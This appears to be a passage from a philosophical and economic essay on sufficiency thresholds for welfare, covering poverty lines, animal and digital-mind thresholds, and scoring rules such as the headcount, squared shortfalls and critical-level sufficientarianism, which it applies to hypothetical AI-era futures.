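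The best-known practical threshold is the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3.00 a day, measured in international dollars at 2021 prices, which adjust for the cost of living in each country. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the World Bank converts governments' own poverty lines to a common scale and takes the median for low-income countries. The median for the 23 countries with data was $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

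The line therefore reflects what the governments of poor countries consider poverty, and it changes when they revise their national lines. In June 2025 the World Bank (2025) raised it from $2.15, mainly because those national lines had gone up. The change added 125 million people to the count of the extremely poor, though new data showed that the world's poorest were slightly better off than earlier estimates had suggested. The Bank also publishes a line of $8.30, the median national line among upper-middle-income countries, while Britain's line is close to $30.

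Decent living standards are defined by a list of goods and services instead of an income. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2024) describes the list most researchers use, which Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min published in 2018. It includes food, clothing, health care, nine years of schooling, a phone for each adult and 30 square metres of living space for a family of up to three. It doesn't include a computer or eating out. Even so, Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021) found in *Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World* that more people lack these standards than have incomes below even medium poverty lines.

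Surveys of how people rate their lives provide a third kind of threshold. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. It counts them as thriving if they rate their current life at least 7 and expect to be at 8 or higher in five years.

| Line | Level | People below it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty | $3.00 a day | 811 million, or 1 in 10 |
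| Upper-middle-income poverty line | $8.30 a day | 3.7 billion, nearly half |
| Typical rich-country poverty line | About $30 a day | About 80% |
| Decent living | A list of goods and services | About 80% |
| Gallup's "thriving" | 7 now and 8 expected | 67% of adults in the median country |

The first two counts come from the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), the decent-living figure from *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all* (2024), and the last row from Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives*, which reports 2024 results for 142 countries. The share of humanity that lacks enough ranges from a tenth to a majority depending on the line, a difference of several billion people. Someone who says that AI should give everyone "enough" could mean any of these lines.

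Researchers have also tried to find the neutral level on these scales. A sufficiency threshold should be well above it. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates on a scale from 0 to 10, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82.

Much of the spread comes from how the question was worded. In one British pilot, people asked when life is no longer worth living gave an average of 1.26, while people asked where satisfied turns into dissatisfied gave 5.30. The lowest estimate came from asking 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point life is worse than dying. The highest came from asking what level would be minimally acceptable for living another year, which sounds closer to asking about having enough. Most of the samples were small, although one survey of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain gave estimates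 of 2.39 and 2.54.

The choice of neutral point changes how much a treatment is worth. Suppose one gives someone 30 more years at 7 out of 10. If the neutral point is 5, it adds 2 × 30 = 60 WELLBYs, a unit equal to one point on the scale for one person for one year. If the neutral point is 2, it adds 150. The choice also affects how many people now alive seem to have lives that are bad for them. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) cites official figures in which only about 1% of British respondents report satisfaction below 2, but many people around the world are below 5. Dupret and Plant don't think surveys alone can determine the neutral point, because the right one may depend on whether welfare consists of happiness or satisfaction. For now, a planner should test a floor with several neutral points.

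### Is the floor already affordable?

The world can clearly afford to bring nearly everyone up to the lowest line. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries that are home to half the world's poor. It estimates that cash transfers could cut the poverty rate in those countries from 12% to 1% for $170 billion a year. Extended to the whole world, the cost would be about 0.3% of global GDP. That is 5.5 times the cost if officials knew exactly how far each person was below the line, but only about a fifth of the cost of paying everyone a basic income. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the study gives the poverty line as $2.15 a day, so reaching $3.00 would cost more, though probably still a small share of world income.

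Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, estimate that a decent life takes an average of 22 gigajoules of energy per person per year. A gigajoule is roughly the energy in 30 litres of petrol. The world used 55 gigajoules per person in 2015. Because of inequality within countries, they would need an average of 43 gigajoules per person to bring their poorest tenth up to standard without internal redistribution, which is still below 55. But half of countries use less than they would need to do this. India needs an average of about 38 gigajoules per person to provide its poorest people with 20.5, and it uses 17. At current growth rates and levels of inequality, at least one country in five will still fall short in 2100.

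McElroy and O'Neill are less optimistic. They calculated that supplying the same list of goods through the supply chains that served Britain in 2012 would take 89 gigajoules per person and a 26-hour working week. A more generous standard, based on what British focus groups considered the minimum acceptable, would take 165 gigajoules and 53 hours. They conclude that neither standard is sustainable worldwide without large improvements in how economies supply goods. The two studies use different methods, so their energy figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap depends on whether one assumes efficient provision or the economy as it is.

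Transformative AI could remove most of the labour constraint, because machines would do those 53 hours of work, but it wouldn't automatically give poor people a share of the output. According to the World Bank's 2026 report, nearly all poor households have just one productive asset, their own ability to work, and the report's main proposal for ending poverty is more and better jobs. If AI made human labour nearly worthless, the world could afford a much higher floor while the poorest people lost their only means of reaching it. The world can already afford to get almost everyone above the extreme poverty line, but 811 million people are still below it.

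### Animals

So far the thresholds have applied to humans. If animals count too, one threshold for all species makes little sense, because no lizard could reach a level that is decent for a person. Kyllönen's *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* proposes a different threshold for each species. It draws on Martha Nussbaum's idea that an animal should be able to "flourish as the sort of thing it is" and on Shelly Kagan's suggestion that the threshold should rise with an individual's psychological capacities. Kagan treats species only as a convenient guide to what an animal can feel and do.

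Many wild animals have enormous numbers of young, most of which starve or get eaten within days. If each counts as a life below the threshold, their deaths could outweigh every human concern, and people might even have a duty to stop predators from hunting or to let some species die out. Kyllönen replies that an insect's threshold is so low that no insect can fall far below it, so the total shortfall isn't enormous.

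Setting different thresholds for different species reduces the risk that huge numbers of short-lived animals will outweigh people, but doesn't remove it if shortfalls add up. Suppose the threshold is 20 for a person and 0.02 for a fish, and that a young fish which dies almost at once has a welfare level of 0. Its shortfall is a thousandth of that of a person at 0. But a large cod can lay millions of eggs, and a million dead hatchlings would have a combined shortfall of 20,000, the same as 1,000 people at 0.

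Some writers avoid this by saying that being eaten is part of a gazelle's flourishing. Kyllönen quotes Elizabeth Cripps's sensible reply that it's hard to see how a painful death from a tiger contributes to that gazelle's life. He also proposes a second threshold, for whether a population is large enough to support its members' flourishing. This gives people a reason to protect endangered species and to be careful about removing predators, which have needs of their own. A planner who finds wild animals too difficult could start with the animals people keep, since people already control their lives.

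### Digital minds

Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, have welfare, but if some do, a future like Vast might consist mostly of digital minds, which run on computers. Kagan's approach extends to them easily because it depends on capacities, not biology. It could also set a far higher threshold for a mind whose capacities far exceed a human's. If such a mind had a threshold of 20,000 and was at 10,000, its shortfall would equal the combined shortfall of 500 people at 0, though it might be living better than any human ever has.

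Lifespan also makes the threshold hard to set, because a welfare level in the example futures describes a whole life. Suppose someone starts a digital mind, has it work pleasantly for ten minutes and then deletes it. Its lifetime welfare would be close to 0, far below the threshold of 20. A child who dies young would fall short in the same way. Yet a mind with a barely positive life, gaining only 0.01 a year, would reach 20 after 2,000 years. A yearly threshold of 0.25, the average for a person who reaches 20 over 80 years, would avoid both problems, since the digital mind might easily match that rate for ten minutes and the long-lived mind would not. But by that standard, a person who lived well and died at 25 would have had enough.

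Copying a digital mind makes it unclear how many lives there are. If a company runs a million identical copies of a mind for a day and then deletes all but one, this could count as a million lives, almost all of them very short, or as a single life. The company has put nearly a million individuals below a lifetime threshold if each copy is a separate life, but it may have harmed nobody if they are all one life. Any rule that counts people below a threshold therefore has to specify how to count copies, because the owner of the computers could otherwise change the result in seconds by making or deleting them.

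Designers might also be able to choose what a digital mind wants. A company could build workers that were content to serve it and wanted nothing else, and they would pass a contentment test even if they were given very little. Huseby's condition that people be content for good reason is meant for cases like this, but it's hard to apply. Manipulation normally means interfering with preferences that a person already has, and these minds had no earlier preferences to interfere with. If all designed preferences counted as manipulation, no designed mind could count as content, however well it lived. A better test might be whether the mind would still endorse its situation after learning about the alternatives, provided that its designers hadn't fixed the answer in advance.

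Davies infers that something is intolerable partly from what people give up to avoid it. This kind of evidence is weak for possible digital minds because a developer could train a system to show that behaviour or to hide it. Until researchers have better evidence, it would be easier to check whether people follow requirements for treating possible digital minds, such as not training them to conceal distress, than whether those minds meet a welfare threshold.

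### Stating a threshold so that others can test it

Someone who proposes a threshold should be able to answer these questions:

1. What does it measure, and in what units? If it covers several goods, can more of one make up for less of another?
2. Does it apply to a day, a year or a whole life?
3. What is the level, and what changes in a person's life at that point to justify it?
4. How far could the level move up or down before the verdict on a given future changed?
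5. Which beings does it cover? Does the level vary with their capacities, and does each copy of a digital mind count separately?
6. What evidence would show that someone was below it, and when would their own report not be enough?
7. What finding would show that the line was in the wrong place? For an income line, one example would be a survey in which many people just above it found their lives intolerable.

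## Scoring an outcome when some people fall short

If a floor requires everyone to reach the threshold, an outcome with one person at 19 fails and so does an outcome with a billion people at 5, though the second is far worse. To compare failing outcomes, planners need a rule for scoring shortfalls. The easiest choices to start with are those in which the same people exist whatever planners do, so that only their welfare levels differ.

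Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter that some had more than others. In 2007 Paula Casal divided this view into a positive thesis, that it is especially important for people to live above the threshold, and a negative thesis, that certain other distributive concerns, such as inequality among people who already have enough, don't matter. Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007) reports that Casal concluded sufficiency can supplement equality and priority for the worse off, but can't replace them.

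The negative thesis is the more controversial of the two. *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp 2003) supports it with an example about chocolate. Ten people are in pain at a welfare level of 1, and 15,000 people are doing very well at 98. Society can either raise each of the ten by 50 units or give each of the 15,000 a chocolate worth 1 unit. Suppose that gains matter more the worse off a person is, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth 100 points, going from 2 to 3 is worth 99, and so on down to 3 points for going from 98 to 99. Relieving the pain then scores 37,750 and the chocolates score 45,000. Giving less weight to people who are well off doesn't solve the problem, since a larger number of chocolates would still score higher.

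Crisp also imagines a choice in Beverly Hills between giving fine wine to 10 people at 80 or to 10,000 people at 90. He sees no reason to favour the people at 80 just because they are worse off. That seems right, but it only shows that the worse off have no special claim once they are rich. The wine could still have value, and a utilitarian would give it to the larger group.

### Counting people or measuring shortfalls

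Write *s*ᵢ for person *i*'s shortfall, which is θ − *u*ᵢ for anyone below the threshold and 0 for everyone else. A planner could try to minimise any of these scores:

- the headcount, which is the number of people with *s*ᵢ > 0
- the total shortfall, *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ
- the squared shortfall, *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Squaring gives extra weight to the worst off. If θ is 20, a person at 18 adds 4 to the squared shortfall and a person at 5 adds 225.

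Suppose five people are at 5, five are at 18, and there are 10 units of welfare to give out.

| Score (lower is better) | Before | Raise the five at 18 to 20 | Raise the five at 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Total shortfall | 85 | 75 | 75 |
| Squared shortfall | 1,145 | 1,125 | 865 |

Suppose the threshold is 20, five people are at 18, five are at 5, and a planner has 10 units to distribute. A planner who wants the fewest people below the threshold helps those at 18, because 10 units can bring all five of them to 20 but can't bring even one person there from 5. If the planner minimises the total shortfall instead, the two groups have equal priority, since the total falls by 10 either way. Minimising the sum of squared shortfalls strongly favours the people at 5. Sharing the units equally among them lowers that sum by 280, compared with 200 if one of them gets all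 10 and 20 if the units are shared equally among the people at 18.

The disagreement is starker in Crowded, where 1,000 billion people are at 12. Suppose planners could move welfare between people without losing any, and took all 12 units from 400 billion people to bring the other 600 billion up to 20. By headcount this is a huge improvement, because the number of people below 20 falls from 1,000 billion to 400 billion, although those 400 billion now have lives no better for them than unconsciousness. The total shortfall stays at 8,000 billion, and the squared shortfall rises from 64,000 billion to 160,000 billion.

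*Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) discusses this objection to the headcount, crediting it to the economist John Roemer. It replies that the rule may capture a common intuition about triage, the practice of concentrating scarce medicine on the patients it can save. Suppose, as in a similar example of Frankfurt's, that ten patients need 5 doses each to survive and a hospital has 40 doses. All ten die if the doses are split equally, but an unequal split can save eight. Triage makes sense here because 4 doses are wasted on a patient who dies anyway, whereas someone in Crowded still benefits from twelve units of welfare. Counting heads therefore suits thresholds at which falling slightly short is about as bad as falling far short, and few plausible thresholds for a decent life are like that.

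Sufficientarians can disagree about this because "priority below the threshold" is ambiguous. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, notes that it can mean priority for benefits to people below the threshold, or for benefits that lift people over it. He thinks sufficientarians should accept both kinds of priority and say which comes first when they conflict, as they do in the ten-person example.

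Under the squared rule, many small shortfalls can still outweigh one terrible one. In another of Crisp's examples, one person is in a torture chamber at 1 and several thousand people have migraines at 20. Society can either bring the torture victim up to 20 or raise everyone else to 21. With his threshold of 25, rescuing the victim lowers the total squared shortfall by 551 and easing one migraine lowers it by 9, so easing 62 migraines outweighs rescuing the victim. Cubing the shortfalls raises the number to 225, and no fixed power removes the problem. Crisp answers that a rule could put much more weight on the size of the benefit to each person, but he doesn't say how much.

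### How the rules do on standard tests

Economists often judge such rules by general conditions, or axioms. The Pareto axiom requires that an outcome gets better if someone gains and nobody loses. The transfer axiom requires that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes an outcome worse. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in people's welfare.

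| Rule | Pareto | Transfer | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Total shortfall | Fails above θ | Holds | Holds |
| Squared shortfall | Fails above θ | Holds | Holds |
| Absolute priority: lowest squared shortfall first, then highest total welfare to break ties | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Extra weight: total welfare minus a multiple of the squared shortfall | Holds | Holds | Holds |

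An example from Alcantud and colleagues, converted to the scale used here, shows the headcount failing the transfer test. One person is at 25 and another is at 0. Moving 10 units from the first to the second leaves them at 15 and 10, which is far more equal, but the headcount gets worse because neither person now reaches 20. The total shortfall passes the test only weakly, because a transfer between two people who both stay below the line doesn't change it, although such a transfer lowers the squared shortfall.

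Despite these failures, counting heads follows from conditions that look fairly innocent. Chambers and Ye's theorem derived it from one set of them, and Alcantud and colleagues derive it from another. They scale welfare so that it has a lowest and a highest possible level, here 0 and 100, and assume a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes. They then prove that the headcount is the only rule that satisfies all of these:

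1. Monotonicity: raising people's welfare never makes an outcome worse.
2. Separability: people whose welfare is the same in both outcomes don't affect the comparison.
3. Prioritarian threshold: there is a level such that having everyone at it is better than having one person below it and all the others level with one another, however high they are.
4. Absolute individual improvement: if outcome A is better than outcome B, then raising one person in A to 100 can't make A worse than B, whatever happens to that person in B.

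Suppose there are two people, Ann and Ben, and the threshold is 20. By condition 3, it is better for both to be at 20 than for Ann to be at 100 and Ben at 19. If Ben is then raised to 100 in both outcomes, having Ann at 20 is no worse than having her at 100, by condition 4, and no better, by condition 1. So raising Ann from 20 to 100 adds no value, as the negative thesis claims.

Condition 4 is the weak point because it ignores how much the person gains. Suppose Ann does worse in A than in B, and A is better overall only because Ben does much better in it. If Ben's level then rises to 99.9 in B and 100 in A, A's only advantage is 0.1 for Ben, yet the condition still forbids ranking A below B. Alcantud and colleagues aren't defending the headcount, and they say anyone who finds one of the conditions unacceptable should reject the rule.

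Moving the threshold doesn't fix the headcount rule. A low threshold makes the rule ignore most of what happens to people, and a high one makes it more likely to sacrifice the destitute for people just short of the line. One possible repair is to rank outcomes by headcount first and use total welfare to break ties. This satisfies Pareto, but it still fails the transfer test and gives up noninterference, a liberal principle that the headcount satisfies. Noninterference says that society shouldn't turn its ranking against someone because of a gain or loss that affects only them. Mariotti and Veneziani had shown earlier that no complete and consistent ranking can combine noninterference with even a weak form of Pareto, unless it follows one person's interests.

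### Absolute priority

Crisp's own rule gives absolute priority to benefits for people below the threshold, unless those benefits are trivial. He imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for anyone who is badly off, but not for people who have enough. Below the threshold, a benefit matters more if it is larger, if more people get it, and if they are worse off, so the rule does not simply count how many people fall short.

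Suppose θ is 20 and society can either raise one person from 19 to 19.1 or raise a million people from 25 to 80. Under absolute priority, raising the one person is better, even though the million people would gain 55 million units between them, 550 million times as much.

Crisp considers a case of this kind, with a threshold of 25, in which raising one person from 22 to 24 takes priority over raising any number of people from 26 to 100. He accepts this because he thinks there is something special about helping a person who still calls for compassion. But earlier in the paper he rejects absolute priority for the single worst-off person, suggesting it is almost absurd that a chocolate for someone at 8.9 would come before relieving the serious pain of 1,000 people at 9.1. To defend both judgments, he has to say that people at 9.1 are badly off and people at 26 aren't, which makes the small difference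 between 24 and 26 very important.

He could say that a gain of 0.1 is trivial and so has no priority. But planners would then need a second line, between trivial and serious benefits. Small benefits also add up. Ten policies that each gave the person at 19 another 0.1 would bring them to 20, yet if planners judged each policy on its own, they could choose a slightly better vacation for the rich over it every time.

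Small losses add up too. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that a society which ignored trivial losses to the well off would eventually take away everything they had above the threshold. His argument rests on three factual assumptions, for which he offers no data but which seem reasonable:

- Society can give every healthy person enough income.
- It can't prevent every illness, accident and crime that pushes someone below the threshold, whatever it spends.
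- Spending more would always prevent some of them.

Lowering the speed limit by one mile per hour barely inconveniences most drivers but prevents a few terrible injuries, so absolute priority requires it. The same reasoning applies to each further reduction until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars, or the economic damage pushes more people below the threshold than the safer roads keep above it. It would also require abolishing the chocolate industry, because lorries carrying chocolate sometimes hit people. The threshold was meant to be a minimum for everyone, but this reasoning also makes it a maximum.

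A sufficientarian could reply that a society needs wealth above the threshold to pay for research and care, so their view wouldn't reduce everyone to 20 in practice. This answers part of the objection, but the well off would still keep their wealth only as a means of helping others.

Timmer points out that Rawls, like sufficientarians, used absolute priority, giving it to basic liberties over equal opportunity and to equal opportunity over the distribution of resources. A critic who objects to absolute priority as such must therefore reject Rawls's ordering too. Still, it is easier to believe that freedom of speech differs in kind from income than that a life at 19.9 differs in kind from a life at 20.1.

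### Weaker priority and a second threshold

Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with the claim that people's reasons for benefiting someone change at the threshold but don't disappear. The simplest version might count each unit of welfare below the threshold 100 times and each unit above it once. Raising one person from 19 to 19.1 then counts for 10, far less than the 55 million for raising a million people from 25 to 80.

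The weight doesn't have to drop suddenly. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes a "weak sufficientarianism" in which extra concern for the worse off shrinks continuously to nothing as people approach the threshold. Above it, gains still count according to their size and the number of people who get them. One formula with these properties is

V = (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ) − *w*(*s*₁² + … + *s*ₙ²),

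where *w* sets the strength of the priority. If *w* is 1, a small gain for someone at 5 counts 31 times as much as the same gain for someone above 20. For someone at 19 it counts 3 times as much, and the difference vanishes at 20. This is a practical advantage, because an error of a few tenths in placing the threshold changes very little.

Some sufficientarians think any fixed weight gives the poor too little protection. In *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, Timmer (2024) supposes that a unit of relief from deprivation is worth 100 and a unit for an affluent person is worth 1. Giving 101 affluent people a unit each would then take priority over giving one deprived person a unit. With the same weights in Vast, lifting the billion people at 5 to the threshold would be worth 1,500 billion. Planners would choose that over giving each of the 1,000 billion people at 80 one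 more unit, but not over giving them two units each.

Timmer's solution uses two thresholds, one for deprivation and one for affluence. Relieving deprivation has absolute priority over making affluent people better off. In every other case planners weigh gains against each other, but his view doesn't specify the weights. He defends this view for choices between generations that don't overlap, and says it might also apply within a single generation.

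In his example, the deprivation threshold is 10, the affluence threshold is 100, and one person's welfare is weighed against that of billions of people in another generation. He would accept leaving the one person at 9 and raising the billions to 10,000 instead of having everyone at 10, because the billions would also gain the whole range between the thresholds. But he prefers having the billions at 100 and the one person at 10 to having the billions at 10,000 and the one person at 9.

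This deals with the case of the million people. If the deprivation threshold is 20 and the affluence threshold is 60, most of their gain lies between the two, so it can outweigh a gain of 0.1 for the person at 19. There is still a sharp line, but it is now at the affluence threshold. Using Timmer's own thresholds, someone at 9 has absolute priority over someone at 101 but not over someone at 99, though the lives at 99 and 101 are almost equally good. He accepts this as unavoidable in a view he thinks is better than its rivals. Widerquist's argument also applies at the affluence threshold. Affluent people would have to keep giving up what they had above it as long as doing so could reduce anyone's deprivation.

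Carl Knight objects that weaker versions of sufficientarianism need more specification than a view that simply gives extra weight to the worse off. Both require specifying how quickly the weight falls as welfare rises, but weak sufficientarianism also requires specifying where the threshold is and how the weights change there. This is a good objection to anyone who hoped a threshold would simplify these judgments. It matters less to planners who need a threshold anyway to define which outcomes are acceptable. They could use it only for that purpose and rank outcomes by a simpler rule, which would fit Casal's conclusion that sufficiency supplements priority.

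### When almost everyone has far more than enough

These differences would matter more after a successful AI transition, because most people might be far above any plausible threshold. In Vast, absolute priority would let planners lower everyone at 80 to 20 to achieve one small gain below the threshold. Timmer's view, with thresholds of 20 and 60, would let them lower those people to 60. The range between his thresholds protected the million people at 25, but it gives little protection in Vast, where everyone is either deprived or affluent.

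Suppose a billion people started at 5, and planners had raised all but one of them to the threshold, with the last one now at 19. Any two economic policies would probably affect that person at least slightly differently. Under absolute priority, that difference would settle the choice, whatever the policies did for everyone else.

The last shortfall might be a classification error. If officials wrongly classified one person in a billion as below the threshold, a population the size of Vast's would contain about 1,000 false cases. Under absolute priority, planners could make enormous sacrifices for people who were not below the threshold.

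A large but finite weight would avoid this and still require planners to help nearly everyone they could. Bringing the billion people in Vast up to 20 takes 15 billion units, less than 0.02% of total welfare. Even if the better off lost 100 units for each unit gained, people at 80 would fall only to 78.5, and any weight above 100 would require planners to help. A weight of 1,000 would require them to help even if the better off lost up to 1,000 units for each unit gained. They would stop only when the loss to others became extreme, as it might for a very rare disease that nobody knew how to treat.

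The score doesn't determine when an outcome with some shortfalls is still acceptable. Planners could decide this by limiting how many people fall below the threshold and how far they fall. For example, they might accept at most 1 person in 1,000 below 20 and nobody below 10. Vast would narrowly meet the first limit, with 1 person in 1,001 below 20, but fail the second because those people are at 5. The second limit also makes the target harder to game. Without it, a government could meet its target by lifting people from 18 to 20 and leaving everyone at 5 where they were.

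## Deciding whether more people make an outcome better

The rules for scoring shortfalls compared outcomes in which the same people exist, but decisions about AI will probably change how many people exist as well as how well they live. A civilisation with advanced AI might settle other star systems, with room for far more people than Earth, and anyone with enough computers could quickly make a million copies of a digital mind. Many people expect future lives to greatly outnumber present ones. Floris (2026) lists this expectation among the premises of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

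Modest has 10 billion people and Vast has 1,001 billion, so a comparison between them depends partly on how much the extra 991 billion lives improve the outcome, if at all. How bad extinction would be, apart from its effects on people now alive, also depends partly on the value of additional lives.

### Subtracting a critical level from each life

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism in 1984. It scores an outcome by subtracting the critical level α from each person's welfare and adding up the results:

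V = (*u*₁ − α) + (*u*₂ − α) + … + (*u*ₙ − α).

If α is 0, this is total utilitarianism. If α is 20, a person at 50 adds 30 to the score and a person at 12 subtracts 8. The table applies α = 20 to the example futures, with figures in billions.

| Future | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10 × (50 − 20) | 300 |
| Crowded | 1,000 × (12 − 20) | −8,000 |
| Vast | 1,000 × (80 − 20) + 1 × (5 − 20) | 59,985 |
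| Extinction | no lives | 0 |

The ranking from best to worst is Vast, Modest, Extinction, Crowded. Total utilitarians instead put Crowded second.

The main reason to set α above 0 is to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that for any population in which everyone has an excellent life, some much larger population with lives barely better than neutral would be better. Modest has a total of 500 billion, so 5,001 billion people at 0.1 would be better, with a total of 500.1 billion. If digital minds can have welfare, a company could act on this conclusion by filling its computers with minds that are barely glad to exist. With α at 20, each life at 0.1 lowers the score by 19.9, so no number of them could outrank Modest.

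A positive critical level has its own unpleasant implication, which Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. It can be better to add people whose lives are bad for them than people whose lives are good for them. A fifth future with a billion people at −100, a level of terrible suffering, would score 1 × (−100 − 20) = −120 billion, far above Crowded, where everyone's life is better than neutral. On a small scale, adding 16 people at 12 lowers the score by 128, while adding one person at −100 lowers it by only 120.

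Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, argues that the sadistic conclusion is a less serious threat than it appears and that a natural compromise can resolve it. He is more worried that critical-level utilitarianism gives the best-off members of a population undue power over the population's ranking. For example, with a critical level of 20, one person at 9,000 would add 8,980 to the score, more than offsetting the 8,000 subtracted by 1,000 people at 12. This would rarely matter among humans but could matter a great deal if some digital minds were capable of far more welfare than any person.

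Choosing a different α doesn't help, because any α above 0 leads to the sadistic conclusion and any α of 0 or below leads to the repugnant one. *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) cites an earlier proof that, given one mild assumption about trade-offs, no complete ranking that compares populations of the same size by total welfare can avoid both conclusions. The paper also explains why almost nobody in the field ranks populations by average welfare. If everyone is at −60, adding someone at −50 raises the average, so creating another miserable person would count as an improvement.

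Very short lives are another problem. If a digital mind runs pleasantly for ten minutes and its lifetime welfare is close to 0, adding it lowers the score by almost 20. A million such minds would cancel out more than 660,000 people with lifetime welfare of 50, even though nobody ever suffered. Setting the critical level per year of life, like a yearly threshold, would avoid this.

### Putting shortfalls first

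Critical-level utilitarianism gives no special importance to having enough. In Vast, the billion people at 5 lower the score by 15 billion, and the other lives raise it by 60,000 billion. A sufficientarian who accepts absolute priority will put those billion people first.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, worked out how to do this when population size varies. Their rule, critical-level sufficientarianism, compares two outcomes in two steps:

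1. For each outcome, take everyone below θ and add up *u*ᵢ − θ. The outcome with the higher total, which means the smaller shortfall, is better.
2. If the totals are equal, take everyone at or above θ and add up *u*ᵢ − α. The outcome with the higher total is better.

The full version of this rule first transforms welfare so that a gain below the threshold counts for more if the person is worse off. It can also add a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold. As the penalty grows, the first step gets closer to counting the people below the threshold. With the penalty, the rule can fail the transfer axiom, as the headcount does, when a transfer pulls the better-off person below the threshold.

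The next table uses the simplified version without a penalty, and sets both θ and α at 20.

| Future | Step 1: below 20 | Step 2: at or above 20 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0 | 300 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Vast | −15 | 60,000 | 3 |
| Crowded | −8,000 | 0 | 4 |

Extinction therefore ranks above Vast, a future in which 99.9% of people flourish. The 60,000 billion in the second step doesn't count, because the first step already ranks the two futures. The result also doesn't depend on how badly off the billion people are. If planners raised all but one of them to 20 and left the last one at 19.9, Extinction would still rank higher.

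Giving more weight to the worst off doesn't help either. If planners squared the shortfalls, Vast would score 225 billion, Crowded 64,000 billion, and Extinction still 0. Extinction's score is fair because everyone who has already lived appears in all four outcomes, and under this rule people whose welfare is the same in two outcomes don't affect how those outcomes compare.

The rule looks much better for a population of fixed size. If there is enough for everyone to reach the threshold, the rule amounts to maximising total welfare, or a transformed version of it, while keeping everyone at or above that threshold. Bossert and colleagues point to experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which this kind of principle won more support than either pure utilitarianism or giving all priority to the worst off. But that support is for a way of sharing things among people who exist, and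 someone can favour a guaranteed minimum for their fellow citizens without thinking it would be better if there were no citizens.

### Why the critical level can't be below the threshold

Bossert and colleagues prove that α must be at least as high as θ if we accept absolute priority, the Pareto axiom, and a critical level that is the same for every population. Under those assumptions, we can't lower α enough for adding a person at 15 to improve the outcome. Lowering it might seem natural, because a life at 15 is good for the person living it even though they don't have enough.

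The proof is by contradiction. Suppose θ is 20 and α is 10, and start with a population of one person, Ann, at 5.

1. Adding Ben at 10 makes the outcome neither better nor worse, because 10 is the critical level.
2. By Pareto, it is better for Ben to be at 15 than at 10. So Ann at 5 and Ben at 15 is better than Ann alone.
3. Ann and Ben are both below the threshold. By absolute priority, the first group must stay ahead whoever joins either group above the threshold. Let Cara join the first group at 50, and let Cara at 50 and another person at 30 join Ann.
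4. Ann at 5, Ben at 15 and Cara at 50 must therefore be better than Ann at 5, Cara at 50 and someone at 30. Now let that someone be Ben. The only difference is that Ben is at 15 in the first outcome and 30 in the second, so by Pareto the second is better.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so α can't be 10, and the same argument rules out any other level below θ. The contradiction comes from counting Ben's existence at 15 as an improvement below the threshold, where improvements have absolute priority. Adding Ben with a deprived life would then improve the outcome more than adding him with enough.

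Absolute priority therefore implies that creating people with good lives can make the world worse. If θ is 20, creating someone with a welfare level of 19 does so, however glad that person is to be alive. The higher planners set the threshold for a decent life, the more good lives this applies to.

Planners can avoid this problem by giving up absolute priority. One of the weaker rules for a fixed population subtracts *w* times the sum of squared shortfalls from total welfare. When *w* is 1, its critical level is 16, because a person at 16 adds 16 in welfare but loses 4² = 16 for falling short. The rule scores Vast at 79,780 billion, Modest at 500 billion, Extinction at 0 and Crowded at −52,000 billion. Vast stays first until *w* passes about 353. The rule still leads to the sadistic conclusion, because adding nine people at 12 lowers the score by 468, while adding one person at −1 lowers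 it by 442. But it avoids ranking a flourishing world below an empty one because of a single shortfall. That problem seems to merit more concern in practice, since almost any large future will include someone who falls short.

### Avoiding both conclusions, and the price

Bossert and colleagues also find that the only versions of critical-level sufficientarianism that avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion are those that set θ at the neutral level and α above it.

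A threshold above 0 rules out the repugnant conclusion, because lives at 0.1 count as shortfalls. But it leads to the sadistic conclusion, because enough people between 0 and θ will have a bigger combined shortfall than one person in misery. If θ is exactly 0, only lives that are bad for the people living them count in the first step, so adding bad lives is always worse than adding good ones. A positive α then prevents an outcome from winning in the second step through huge numbers of barely good lives.

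With θ at 0 and α at 20, nobody in the example futures is below the threshold, so all four tie in the first step. The second step gives the same scores as critical-level utilitarianism, so the ranking is Vast, Modest, Extinction, Crowded.

The drawback is that absolute priority now protects people only from lives worse than no experience at all. A person at 5 in Vast has no special claim from the threshold, though planners could still give some extra weight to people who are worse off. The threshold therefore no longer does what anyone who adopted sufficientarianism to secure a decent life for everyone wanted it to do.

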